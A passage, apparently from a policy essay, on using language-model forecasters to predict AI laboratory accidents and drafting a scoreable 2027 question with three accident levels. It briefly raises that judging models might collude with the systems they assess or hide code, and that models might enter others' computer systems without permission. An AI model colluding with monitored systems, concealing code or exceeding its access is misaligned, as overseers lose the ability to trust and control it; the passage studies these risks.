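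The proposal removes the employees' financial motives and avoids relying on employees who choose to speak, but it does not yet have good enough forecasters. Abaluck finds that the best language models now forecast as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. He would first test them on frequent events, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models, and keep human forecasters involved until the language models caught up.

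Models might also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to judge. Abaluck suggests using models from different developers and keeping their identities secret from the laboratories, but admits it may be impossible to stop an advanced model from hiding code.

A forecast of disaster "if work continues" is also hard to score, because it can be tested only if work does continue. Forecasts high enough to trigger a pause, which matter most, would therefore go untested. Organisers could check only forecasts below the trigger and forecasts of smaller events.

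### A question about laboratory accidents that could be resolved

Abaluck lists what a forecasting question must specify in advance: the conditions under which it applies, the event and its threshold, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the role AI must have played. The incidents of 2026 suggest that a question about laboratories also needs rules for counting and for what qualifies as evidence. A question for 2027 could read as follows.

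> How many accidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 1 January and 31 December 2027 will reach each of the three levels below, anywhere in the world? An accident counts if it began in the training, testing or internal use of an AI model, if nobody at the laboratory intended it, and if the harm would not have happened without it. Misuse by outsiders and theft of a model do not count. Accidents with a shared origin count as one. Before forecasting begins, the organisers will name three judges with no ties to any laboratory, who will decide the counts from company disclosures, official reports and court records published by 31 December 2028.

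| Level | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | A model enters or alters another organisation's computer systems without permission |
| 2 | The accident costs people or organisations outside the laboratory more than $1 million |
| 3 | The accident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage |

The third level, which is close to the threshold in the California and New York laws, would make a poor forecasting question on its own. For four laboratories over one year, someone who accepts the ceiling of 0.4% per laboratory-year would forecast a 1.6% chance, and someone who accepts 1 in 17,000 would forecast about 0.02%. Whichever estimate is right, there will very probably be no such accident that year, so the two forecasters' scores would barely differ.

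Forecasts of first-level accidents would soon show which forecasters are accurate. If all four laboratories had such accidents at the rate estimated for Anthropic, between 0.7 and 7 a year, there would be about 3 to 28 a year in total. Forecasters should also estimate the chance that a first-level accident goes on to reach the third level, because no data exist for that step. Their accuracy at the lower levels would give some reason, though not a strong one, to trust one forecaster's estimate over another's.

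The extra year before the judges decide allows for accidents that are discovered late. At the first level, a laboratory that has not searched its own records for 2027 should be left out of both the count and the laboratory-years. The organisers should ask each laboratory how many hours its agents worked, so that they can also score forecasts of the risk per hour.
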